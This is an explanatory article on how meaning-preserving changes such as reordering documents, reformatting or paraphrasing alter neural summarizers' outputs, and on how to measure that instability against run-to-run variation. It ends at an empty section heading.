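# How Reordering, Reformatting and Light Edits Change the Output of Neural Summarizers

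## Summarizers, meaning-preserving changes and what should stay the same

A summarizer is software that turns one or more texts into a shorter text with their main content. A neural summarizer does this with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. People who read a summary in place of the sources rely on it to reflect what the sources say. Details of presentation, such as the order of the sources or the position of line breaks, should not change its content.

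The website Rotten Tomatoes collects critics' reviews, and a staff member condenses the reviews of each film into a short statement of the critics' consensus. Suppose a summarizer does this job for a film with mixed reviews. Given the reviews in one order, it might write that the film is uneven but charming, and given the same reviews in another order, that the film has some charm but falls apart. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, fed summarizers the reviews of each film in 100 random orders (ten for GPT-4, to save money) and used a separate model to estimate how favourable each summary was. The critics' consensus does not depend on the order of the reviews, so the estimates for each film should have been the same, but they varied over a fairly wide range.

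Giorgi and colleagues (2022), however, concluded in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* that summarizers are insensitive to the order of the documents they receive. To understand how competent work can produce both results, readers need to know what kind of system each group tested, exactly what it changed and how it scored the output.

### Kinds of summarizer

An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the source. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences, so it can merge two critics' complaints into one clause, but it can also misstate them. Either kind may work on one document or several. Multi-document summarization is usually harder because the texts repeat and contradict each other. The second test case of DeYoung and colleagues was medical evidence, where a summary has to weigh trials that found a treatment effect against trials that found none.

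Most neural systems take in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so several documents must first be combined into one string. The usual method is to join them end to end, with a special marker between documents. This puts the documents in an order, even though, as Giorgi and colleagues note, the documents in such a set usually have no inherent order. The string must also fit within the model's maximum input length. Giorgi and colleagues follow a common rule that gives each document an equal share of that length and cuts off the rest. If the model accepts 4,000 tokens and there are ten articles, it receives only the first 400 tokens of each. Reordering the articles doesn't change which text the model receives, but moving a paragraph within an article can push it past the cutoff.

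The studies compare three families of system. Extractive methods are the oldest, and how reordering affects them depends on how they select sentences. A method that copies the first three sentences depends completely on order. QT, an extractive system in the film experiment, converts the input into numerical codes, groups similar material and copies out representative sentences. This design makes its output independent of the order of the reviews.

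Then there are models trained for summarization, such as PEGASUS, T5 and PRIMERA. Developers take a network that has already learned from a large body of general text and train it further on pairs of source documents and human-written summaries. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this sum as large as possible:

Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x⊕)

Here x⊕ is the joined string of documents and yₜ is the t-th token of the human summary. The model learns to predict each token of the human summary from x⊕ and the summary tokens before it. The formula has no term that rewards the model for producing the same verdict when the documents in x⊕ are reordered.

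Prompted large language models, the third family, get instructions but no extra training for the task. DeYoung and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was a professional movie critic, gave it one worked example, and asked for an opinionated summary in its own words. They arrived at this wording by trial and error. When they simply asked for a summary of the reviews, GPT-4 summarized each one separately. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a neutral overview of three news articles in 150 to 220 words. Ma had in mind services such as Google's AI Overviews, which condense several web pages into one answer. Summaries from this family can differ considerably from those of trained models. GPT-4's film summaries averaged 133 tokens, while the human-written ones averaged 31.

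### The standard as an invariance

Write x for the input, S for the summarizer and S(x) for its summary. Let t be a meaning-preserving change, that is, an alteration of the input that leaves unchanged what it says and what a good summary of it should contain. The standard is then:

content of S(t(x)) = content of S(x)

The two summaries may differ in wording but not in meaning. A system passes if one summary reads "Critics found the film dull" and the other reads "The film bored reviewers," but it fails if the other reads "Critics were split." A failure counts as instability only if the change exceeds run-to-run variation, which is how much the system's summaries differ when the input is identical.

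Software testers call a requirement of this form a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it, for two inputs, as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ (say, x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁), then the outputs of the system f must stand in the relation Rₒ (say, they are equal). Checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer. In one test by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It answered that there was no clear logical relation, but after the input was paraphrased, it answered that the second sentence did follow. At least one of those answers is wrong. Not needing the right answer is very useful in summarization, where a text has many acceptable summaries and a human-written one is expensive.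 Cho and colleagues also keep the instructions to the model fixed and change only the text under test, since a new prompt would be a different experiment.

One part of the scheme is harder to apply to summaries than to labels, which can simply be checked for equality. Whether two summaries have the same content depends on the reader or score used to compare them.

Invariance alone is also a weak requirement, because a summarizer that returned "opinions vary" for every film would satisfy it. Metamorphic testing therefore also covers relations in which the output should change predictably, as *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) notes in its definition. DeYoung and colleagues also tested such a relation. They took films with mixed reviews and deleted the positive ones a tenth at a time until none remained, then did the same with the negative ones. The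 sentiment of the summaries generally changed too little, even though the same systems had produced summaries with different sentiment when only the input order changed.

### How safely a change preserves meaning

Whether a change preserves meaning depends on the text and the task. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, but few general rules emerge from them. For example, a change of tense should alter the answer in question answering but not the result in sentiment analysis. The changes that matter for summarization can still be roughly ranked by how safely they preserve meaning.

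Reordering independent documents is the safest of these changes, because each review or trial report stays intact and none relies on its neighbours. But articles about an unfolding event may carry no dates, so that their order is the only clue to which is the latest, and one document may be a reply to another. Instructions can also make the order matter. Ma put three articles about abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, into all six possible orders, but the prompt always listed the stances as "pro, neutral, and con", which matches only one of those orders. A model might treat that list as labels for the articles. The effect is probably small, but it means that reordering the articles also changed whether the list matched them.

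Changes to layout, such as line breaks, spacing, bullet points and headings, usually don't affect content, but they do when someone flattens a table into running text and the figures lose their column headings. Capitalization is a borderline case. Cho and colleagues' catalogue lists capitalizing a question as harmless, but it also includes a relation in which putting nouns and adjectives in upper case should strengthen a text's sentiment.

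Whether a paraphrase preserves meaning depends on the wording and the task. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) gives replacing "The movie was good" with "The movie was great" as an example of a change that preserves meaning. That is reasonable for a classifier that only sorts reviews into positive and negative. But if a summarizer has to convey how warmly critics received a film, a slightly warmer summary would be correct, because "great" is stronger praise than "good". This problem is common in this kind of testing. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 apparent failures by hand, across several language tasks, only about 60 percent were real faults. Most of the false alarms arose because it is hard to specify how a change in natural-language input should affect the output.

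Moving paragraphs within a document is riskier, because paragraphs depend on each other. A later paragraph may use a term that an earlier one defined, or open with "however" and respond to an earlier point. A paragraph's position can also be informative. News writers put the most important facts at the top, so a summarizer that favours the opening of a news article is following a convention of the genre.

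Shuffling sentences is the least safe of these changes. Take a short report:

> The council approved the bridge on Monday. An engineer then reported cracks in its supports. She asked the mayor to stop the work. He refused.

One shuffled version reads:

> An engineer then reported cracks in its supports. He refused. The council approved the bridge on Monday. She asked the mayor to stop the work.

The pronouns no longer work. "He" now seems to be the engineer, "she" could be anybody, and "its" has nothing before it to refer to. The order of events also seems reversed, because the cracks now appear to come before the vote. The emphasis has changed as well, since the mayor's refusal, which ended the original, is now in the middle and attached to the wrong person. A summarizer might turn the original into "The mayor refused to stop work on a bridge after an engineer found cracks" and the shuffled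 version into "The council approved a bridge despite an engineer's warning". The second summary is false about the events, but it is a reasonable reading of the text the summarizer received, so it would be harsh to call it a summarizer error.

Cho and colleagues' catalogue lists shuffling sentences as a change that should leave the output equivalent, and changing the order of actions as one that should make it different. These expectations conflict in a narrative, where shuffling sentences often changes the order of actions. In other texts it does not. Reviews in the film data, for example, average about 30 tokens, often a sentence or two, so shuffling sentences there would come close to reordering whole reviews.

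### What the scores measure

ROUGE is a family of scores that count words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference text, usually a human-written summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The scores are quick to compute but crude. Against the reference "critics liked the film", the summary "critics disliked the film" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.75 because it shares three of four words, while "reviewers enjoyed the movie", which is much closer in meaning, shares only "the" and gets 0.25.

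The same problem occurred in the film experiment. GPT-4 had a ROUGE-1 of 0.166, well below the 0.262 of Flan-T5-XL, a trained model. Yet the sentiment of GPT-4's summaries correlated at 0.90 with the share of positive reviews, against 0.78 for Flan-T5-XL. Some of the ROUGE gap must come from GPT-4's longer outputs, but its summaries would still have given readers a better idea of what critics thought.

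BERTScore is meant to compare meanings rather than spellings. A language model converts each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's use in its context. Precision is the average similarity between each token in the summary and the most similar token in the reference. Recall is the same calculation starting from the tokens in the reference, and the F1 score combines the two. "Film" and "movie" count as near matches, but "liked" and "disliked" may also match to a degree because they occur in much the same contexts, so a summary that reverses the verdict can still score well.

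Automatic faithfulness checks test whether the source supports what the summary says. SummaC, a widely used one, relies on a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and returns a value between 0 and 1. That model accepts only 512 tokens, so Ma cut each article into chunks, compared the summary with every chunk and averaged the results. A statement that one chunk fully supports will score low against the others, which lowers the average even for a faithful summary.

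The three kinds of score can disagree about the same summaries. Ma found that the overviews were closer, by BERTScore, to whichever article came first. ROUGE-L and SummaC showed no significant effect of position after correction for multiple tests. Ma's explanation for SummaC is that it doesn't detect a mild preference for one article because a condensed overview rarely keeps the explicit statements the check needs.

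Even a perfect faithfulness check would not show whether a summarizer is stable. If half the critics praised a film's acting and half complained about its script, a summary could mention only the acting or only the script and be faithful to the reviews either way.

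## How instability is measured

A metamorphic test checks a relation between a system's outputs when nobody knows the correct output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine such tests with language models and divides a test into four phases. The tester picks source inputs, transforms them into follow-up inputs, runs the system on all of them and checks whether the outputs have the expected relation. The relation can cover many inputs at once, so a tester can put the same reviews in 100 different orders and require every summary to have the same content.

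This logic assumes that a system always gives the same output for the same input, which many language models do not. If a model summarizes the same reviews twice in the same order and describes the film as charming once and tedious once, the relation fails even though the tester has changed nothing. The tester therefore has to compare how much the summaries differ across versions of the input with how much they differ across repeats of a single version.

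### A protocol for any summarizer

The following procedure works for extractive systems, trained models and prompted models alike, because it needs only their outputs.

1. Choose one meaning-preserving change, such as reordering the documents, and keep the instructions, the model version and all settings fixed.
2. Make many versions of each input. Three documents have only six orders, so the tester can use them all. Ten documents have 3,628,800, so the tester has to draw a random sample.
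3. Summarize every version.
4. Compare the summaries of each input with one another, using one of the measures below.
5. Summarize the unchanged input repeatedly, apply the same measure to the repeats, and subtract the result.

The number of repeated runs on the unchanged input should match the number of altered versions, because some measures grow with the number of summaries. A set of reviews has no natural order to serve as the unchanged input, so the tester can pick a few orders at random and repeat each one. The tester can then also see whether some orders produce more varied summaries than others. It helps to mix the repeats and the reordered versions in one batch, because if a company updated its model between separate batches, the update would look like an effect of order.

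An extractive system that involves no chance returns the same sentences every time, so for such a system the last step subtracts zero.

### Four measures

Write s₁, …, s_k for the summaries of k versions of one input. The most general measure is the mean pairwise distance:

D = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here d is a distance between two texts, for example 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (vectors a language model computes to represent each text's meaning). With 100 summaries, the sum runs over 4,950 pairs. The measure includes any difference that d can detect, even unexpected ones, but a reader can't tell from a value of 0.30 what changed.

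A tester who cares about one property can measure that property directly. It might be the summary's sentiment, its length or the fairness gap, which is the difference between the best and the worst represented group's similarity to the summary. If vᵢ is the value for summary sᵢ and v̄ is the mean, then:

range = max vᵢ − min vᵢ

variance = Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² / (k − 1)

Four summaries with sentiment scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 have a range of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.047. The range is easier to explain, but it depends on the two most extreme summaries and tends to grow as the tester adds versions. For normally distributed values, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten versions and 5.0 with 100. In their film experiment, DeYoung and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten orderings per film and the other systems 100, so GPT-4 would show a narrower range even if it were equally unstable.

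Some summaries lead to a yes-or-no conclusion, such as whether a treatment works. If a share p of the versions leads to "yes", the entropy of the conclusion is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If 70 of 100 orders yield "the treatment works" and 30 yield "it doesn't", the entropy is 0.88 bits. It is 0 when all orders agree and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split. It rises steeply at first, so if only five of 100 orders yield the other conclusion, the entropy is already 0.29 bits. The formula treats both conclusions alike, so 30 orders in favour and 70 against also give 0.88 bits. A person or a classifier has to decide which conclusion each summary supports, and a classifier's mistakes can add entropy that has nothing to do with the summarizer.

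When each summary has a quality score Sᵢ, the tester can ask how much a user loses by not getting the best version:

mean drop = (1/k) · Σᵢ (S_max − Sᵢ)

worst drop = S_max − S_min

The worst drop equals the range of the scores. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, used the mean drop and the worst drop on a different task. They took 3,543 four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, scrambled each into all 23 wrong orders, and asked models to restore the expression and explain its meaning. They combined the drops in the explanations' scores into a consistency score, (1 − mean drop) × (1 − worst drop). If four orders scored 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.25, the mean drop would be 0.10, the worst drop 0.25 and the consistency 0.675.

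Kang and colleagues also measured the drop in score from the correct order and divided it by the score for that order, so that a model that never interpreted the expression correctly doesn't count as fragile. This works for idioms and for the sentences of a news article because they have an original order. A set of reviews has no original order, so the best-scoring version is a more natural benchmark.

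High consistency does not necessarily mean high quality, because a model can be consistent by explaining every version badly. Without worked examples or reasoning instructions, Llama-2-7B had the highest consistency of the twelve models (0.731) but restored only 12.6 percent of the expressions. Qwen-3-VL-Think had the lowest consistency (0.539) but restored 30.9 percent.

The drop from the best version is also biased upward, because random error in the scores tends to put the best one above the average even if order has no effect. With 23 scores and a random error of 0.05 (one standard deviation), the best would on average be about 0.10 above the mean. Kang and colleagues collected one output per order, using deterministic decoding, so they had no repeats from which to estimate this error and subtract its effect.

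### Subtracting run-to-run variation

Suppose the summaries of one set of articles differ by 0.30 on average across orders, and by 0.22 across repeats of one order. Then only 0.08 can be put down to order:

0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08

Almost three quarters of the apparent effect would have been there without any reordering.

If run-to-run variance is the same for every order, the variance across orders is the run-to-run variance plus the variance that order causes, so subtracting the first leaves exactly the second. The same is true of cosine distance, because for vectors of length one it equals half the squared straight-line distance. With a distance based on ROUGE, subtraction gives only a rough estimate of the effect of order.

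*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) contains code for a related quantity, the energy distance, which compares two versions of an input and uses repeats of both. The code requests 40 responses to the original prompt and 40 to a version with one word replaced, and then computes:

energy distance = 2 · mean distance between the groups − mean distance within group 1 − mean distance within group 2

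With 0.30 between the groups and 0.22 within each, the result is 0.16, twice the 0.08 above. The code's within-group averages include the distance from each response to itself, which is always zero, so they come out too low, especially in small samples. If two identical prompts produced responses that typically differ by 0.22, the formula would return about 0.01 instead of zero with 40 responses per group, and about 0.09 with five. With only five repeats, it is better to leave out the self-comparisons.

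Subtraction also resolves an ambiguity in the medical example. If 70 of 100 orders yielded "the treatment works" in one run each, those 70 orders might always yield that conclusion and the other 30 never, or the model might reach it 70 percent of the time whatever the order. The entropy is 0.88 bits in both cases. If the tester repeats each order many times, the average entropy within a single order will be 0 in the first case, so subtracting it leaves 0.88 bits. In the second case it will be 0.88 bits, so subtracting it leaves 0.

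Any difference that remains after the subtraction may still be due to chance in the sample. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed a test for this in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They start from the common practice of querying a model once, changing the input, querying it again and comparing the two answers. Each answer is a single draw from a distribution of possible answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the change from chance.

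Say a tester has 20 summaries of the original order and 20 of a new one. The tester computes the similarities among the first 20, then the similarities between the two groups, and measures how far these two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this, which is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. Next, the tester puts all 40 summaries in one pile, deals them at random into two groups of 20 and calculates the divergence again. If order has no effect, the real grouping is just one more random deal. After B random deals, of which c gave a divergence at least as large as the real one, the p-value is:

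p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

If nine of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real value, p is 0.01. The procedure needs no further calls to the model, which are usually the main cost. It shuffles the summaries rather than the similarities because similarities that share a summary are correlated.

With enough summaries, even a trivial shift produces a small p-value, so Rauba and colleagues also report the divergence as an effect size. A large p-value means only that the test found no shift using the chosen similarity score. If the embedding places "the treatment works" close to "the treatment doesn't work", the test may miss a reversal that a doctor would care about.

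### Variation at temperature zero

Run-to-run variation mostly comes from the way language models choose words. At each step the model gives every possible token a score yᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the formula:

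pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the token with the highest score. In theory the same input then always produces the same text, and a researcher could skip the repeated runs.

Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model's output identical from run to run. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), ChatGPT's programs were more alike at temperature zero than at the default of 1, but they still differed. The causes were in dispute at the time. One possible cause was rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics chips don't always add in the same order. If two tokens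 are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports measurements of token probabilities on several kinds of chip and with different batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. Shorter answers were less affected because they contain fewer tokens that can change. Summaries should therefore be affected more than multiple-choice answers, since they are longer and have many places where two words would do equally well. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of changing, a summary of 31 tokens, the average for the human-written film summaries, would change in about 3 percent of repeats, and one of 133 tokens, GPT-4's average, in about 12 percent.

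These figures are only illustrative, because the ChatGPT experiment concerned code and *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* used multiple-choice benchmarks. Neither gives a rate for summaries, but they show that a researcher can't assume the rate is zero. Some models also don't let users set a temperature. GPT-5 is one of them, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

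Temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of order. Suppose a model gives "the treatment works" a probability of 0.51 in one order and 0.49 in another. At temperature zero, the two orders will produce opposite conclusions every time, and repeated runs will show no variation to subtract. At temperature 1, both orders will produce a nearly even mix of conclusions, and subtracting the variation between repeats will leave almost no effect of order. Both results are valid for their own settings, so a test is most useful when it uses the same setting as the summaries people will read.

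### How an average hides instability

Researchers often evaluate a summarizer by scoring each summary against a human-written reference and averaging the scores. If the average stays the same after reordering, it is tempting to conclude that order doesn't matter. Two inputs are enough to show why this doesn't follow:

| | First order | Second order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
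| Input B | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Both scores moved by 0.10, a large change for scores of this size, but in opposite directions, so the average stayed the same. This tends to happen whenever no order is better overall, because shuffling then helps some inputs and hurts others. The larger the test set, the more completely these gains and losses cancel. An unchanged average is therefore good evidence that reordering doesn't make summaries worse in general, but not that any particular summary stays the same.

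In the GPT-5 experiment, the researchers asked the model three times to write test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96 percent every time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

The simplest repair is to drop the signs before averaging. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found that average changes in their scores were often close to zero because of cancellation, and they added the mean absolute change:

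Δ = (1/N) · Σᵢ |Mᵢ(changed) − Mᵢ(original)|

This gives 0.10 for the two inputs in the table. Random variation also no longer cancels out, so Δ will be above zero even for repeats of the same input. The tester therefore has to subtract the value for repeats here too.

Absolute changes still miss some instability. If the reference covers both praise for a film's acting and complaints about its script, a summary with only the praise and one with only the complaints could get the same ROUGE score. Δ would be zero even though they give opposite impressions of the film. Detecting this difference requires comparing the summaries with each other, as the mean pairwise distance does.

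### A hundred summaries of the same document

*Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues, 2026) shows how large run-to-run variation can be even when the input never changes. The study used 32 documents from each of three collections: news articles, medical papers and judgments of the Indian Supreme Court. Three small open models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), each summarized every document 100 times with the same prompt and default settings, producing 28,800 summaries in total.

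Bhatnagar and colleagues scored each summary in two ways. BERTScore compared it with the human-written summary, and AlignScore, an automatic faithfulness check, compared it with the source. If x₁, …, x_k are the scores of k summaries of one document, the document-level stability is:

ε = 1 − max |xᵢ − xⱼ|

A value of 1 means that all summaries got the same score. The stability of a model on a whole collection is the lowest ε of any document in it. These were the results:

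| Collection and score | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| News, AlignScore | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Medical, BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Medical, AlignScore | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Legal, BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Legal, AlignScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

This measure is designed to show the worst case. It reports the most extreme of 4,950 pairs of summaries for the worst of 32 documents, so a single odd summary can determine the result for a whole collection. The AlignScore value of 0.003 for news means that, for at least one article, the check rated one summary as almost perfectly supported by the source and another as almost completely unsupported.

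Figures for one news article give a better idea of ordinary variation. Gemma's 100 summaries had a mean AlignScore of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so large swings were common. The mean cosine similarity between pairs of summaries was 0.82 for Gemma, 0.74 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama. If a researcher ran Llama once on each version of this article and found a mean cosine distance of 0.34 between the summaries, that would be no more than repetition alone produces.

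Llama's results for the same article also show why stability should be reported with a quality score. Its ε for AlignScore was 0.22, the highest of the three models, but its median AlignScore was 0.008, so by this measure at least half of its summaries had almost no support in the source. These results may reflect which version of Llama was tested. Bhatnagar and colleagues say they used versions trained to follow instructions, but their link for Llama leads to the base model, which lacks that training. If they ran the base model, the comparison is unfair to Llama.

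The researchers conclude that Gemma is the most trustworthy of the three summarizers and BERTScore the most trustworthy score. The first conclusion has decent support, since Gemma's summaries of nearly every document were the most similar to one another. The second doesn't follow from the data, because BERTScore may be steady either because the summaries agree or because it barely changes when a summary gets a fact wrong. The study had no human readers to judge which summaries differed in content, and it covered only small models, as the researchers acknowledge.

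### When the score itself is unstable

AlignScore's swings, by contrast, may overstate how much the summaries differed. To test this, Mujahid and colleagues kept the source fixed and had GPT-4o produce seven variants of each summary in three collections (science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers). They scored the originals and the variants with six faithfulness metrics. A metric that measures only faithfulness should give a summary and its paraphrase the same score.

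Such metrics can't process a whole judgment at once, so the researchers scored each summary sentence separately. They retrieved the source sentences most similar to it, along with the sentences around them, scored it against each of these passages, and kept the highest score. The summary's score was the average over its sentences. This avoids the averaging problem in Ma's use of SummaC, but it adds a new source of variation in the score, since rewording a sentence can change which passage is retrieved.

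Mean scores for the court judgments show how much the metrics differ:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Condensed | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
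| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

The clearest evidence comes from the paraphrases, which cut AlignScore by 0.14 on average, more than a quarter of its value, but hardly changed MiniCheck. The effect also depends on the kind of text. On the computer science papers, paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by only 0.01.

Two of the other columns are weaker evidence than they seem. A sentence copied from the source is fully supported, so adding one to a summary should raise the average score, and most of the metrics did rise. The negated variants were meant to state the same facts using negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but GPT-4o often got this wrong. One original summary states that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and its negated variant states that they don't. A separate model classified between 54 and 68 percent of the sentences in the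 negated variants as contradicting the original, against at most about 5 percent for any other kind of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence-by-sentence check can flag negations that are harmless in the context of the whole summary. That may be true of some negations, but not of the example they print, and the drop by half in the MiniCheck and UniEval scores may well have been correct.

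The metrics' settings affect the scores as much as the wording does. When the researchers included two neighbouring sentences on each side of a retrieved sentence instead of none, the mean AlignScore of the original court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64, although the summaries were unchanged. Wan and colleagues found that the order of the source text can also affect faithfulness scores, so a tester who reorders the documents should score every summary against the same copy of the source.

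Subtracting the repeats removes part of this problem. Two summaries of the same input usually differ in wording, so the metric's sensitivity to wording inflates the figures for both repeats and reordered versions. Some of this inflation remains after subtraction if reordering changes the wording more than repetition does. A tester can check for this by paraphrasing some of the summaries, reading the paraphrases to confirm they are accurate, and scoring them. If paraphrasing alone moves the score by 0.14, a shift of 0.10 after reordering is weak evidence that the content changed.

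## Why order and layout can alter a summary

Whether reordering can change a summary depends first on how the summarizer works. Some methods ignore order when they score sentences, so no experiment is needed to show that reordering leaves the scores unchanged. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current abstractive summarizers, use order in several places. Their design shows where reordering can begin to affect the summary, but not how large the effect will be.

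### Methods that ignore order

Erkan and Radev (2011), in *LexRank*, pick the sentences that have most in common with the rest of a set of documents. They represent each sentence by its word counts, with extra weight for rare words, and compute the similarity of every pair of sentences. The simplest score for a sentence is its number of links, that is, how many sentences have a similarity to it above some threshold. A second score gives more weight to links from sentences that are central themselves:

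p(u) = Σᵥ p(v) / deg(v)

The sum is over the sentences v linked to u, and deg(v) is the number of links v has. Each sentence thus divides its score equally among its neighbours.

Neither score uses a sentence's position. Reordering the documents rearranges the rows and columns of the similarity table, but every sentence keeps the same links and therefore the same score. Position matters only if the designer adds it, for example as a bonus for opening sentences, which early extractive systems often had.

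Input order can still affect which sentences a program chooses when their scores tie. Erkan and Radev print eleven sentences from five news reports about Iraq in 1998. At a similarity threshold of 0.3, four of them tie for first place. Two report an announcement by Iraq's vice president, and the other two concern Britain's readiness to bomb Iraq. If a program has room for two sentences and breaks ties by input order, it will choose the two about the announcement when the reports come in the printed order and the two about Britain when they come in reverse. Ties are rare when scores use the similarities themselves instead of a threshold. Input order can also change the sequence of the chosen sentences, because programs usually arrange them in the order of the sources.

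Clustering methods such as QT, the extractive system in the film experiment, can be just as insensitive to order, depending on their design. Many clustering algorithms start from provisional group centres, and if the software picks these by their place in the list, reordering the list can change the groups. The method also depends on order if its neural network reads the joined text instead of converting each sentence into a vector separately.

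### How order enters a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets tokens exchange information. Token i gives every token j it can see a relevance score zᵢⱼ, and the network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = e^(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(zᵢₖ)

The output for token i is an average of the other tokens' vectors (after a learned transformation) with these weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, checked which parts of this computation depend on the order of the documents. They found that only position information and the causal mask do, because the other parts process each token on its own, regardless of its position.

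Without position information or a mask, attention would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of words. One common way to encode position, ALiBi, subtracts m(i − j) from the attention score, where i − j is the distance between the tokens and m is a fixed slope. With m = 0.01, a token gets about 7.4 times the weight of an equally relevant token 200 positions further away. Another, RoPE, rotates the vectors by an angle proportional to their position before comparing them, so the score again depends on distance. In either case, moving an article changes its distance from the point where the model is generating text.

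The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a prompt contains reviews A, B and C in that order, the model processes A without access to the others, B with access to A, and C with access to both. If the order is C, B, A, it processes C first and A with access to the other two. The vectors for all three reviews can therefore differ between the two orders, even without explicit position information. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) accordingly distinguishes how a network represents order from how its structure processes order.

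The mask also causes the network's internal vectors to encode position. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that some components of these vectors rise or fall steadily with a token's position, and that modifying the mask in early layers changes attention in later ones.

GPT-style models mask their input so that each token is processed using only itself and the tokens before it. T5 and PEGASUS apply this mask only to the summary they generate, and process the source with an encoder that uses context from both directions. In those two models, the order of the source can affect how it is processed only through position information, unless the text exceeds the model's input limit.

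### Truncation

Suppose a summarizer accepts 1,024 tokens and is given four articles of 600 tokens each. If the software joins the articles and cuts off the end, the model receives the whole first article, the first 424 tokens of the second and none of the other two. A given article comes third or fourth in 12 of the 24 possible orders and is cut entirely, so its absence from those summaries is not evidence of how the network treats positions.

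Under the equal-share rule, the model instead reads the first 256 tokens of each article, whatever their order. It never reads the other 344, which may hurt the summary. Giorgi and colleagues used this rule, so reordering the articles in their experiment could not change which text the model read. Such a change may be the most powerful way for order to affect a summary.

Truncation can also cause a change in layout to remove content. If a system joins two articles and cuts the result to a fixed length, adding 40 tokens of bullet marks and blank lines to the first article removes another 40 tokens from the second. Many current models accept dozens of articles at once, so this problem mostly affects older models and services that trim their sources to save money.

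### From a small shift to a different summary

Reordering a text without changing its wording slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next words. Like the rounding differences that cause variation at temperature zero, these shifts matter mostly when two words are nearly tied. If "charming" has a probability of 0.51 and "uneven" 0.49 after "Critics found the film", a shift of 0.08 in the difference between their scores can swap their probabilities. The same shift would only lower a probability of 0.99 to 0.989.

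After a swap, the two summaries can diverge. "Charming" might lead to a sentence about the cast and "uneven" to one about the script, and a short summary may then omit the other topic. If a summary had ten near ties and reordering flipped each independently with a probability of 5 percent, about 40 percent of reordered inputs would change at least one choice.

All this follows from how language models generate text, but only testing can show how often the content changes. After diverging, the two summaries may also end up making the same points, with one calling the film charming but uneven and the other uneven but charming.

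### How layout enters

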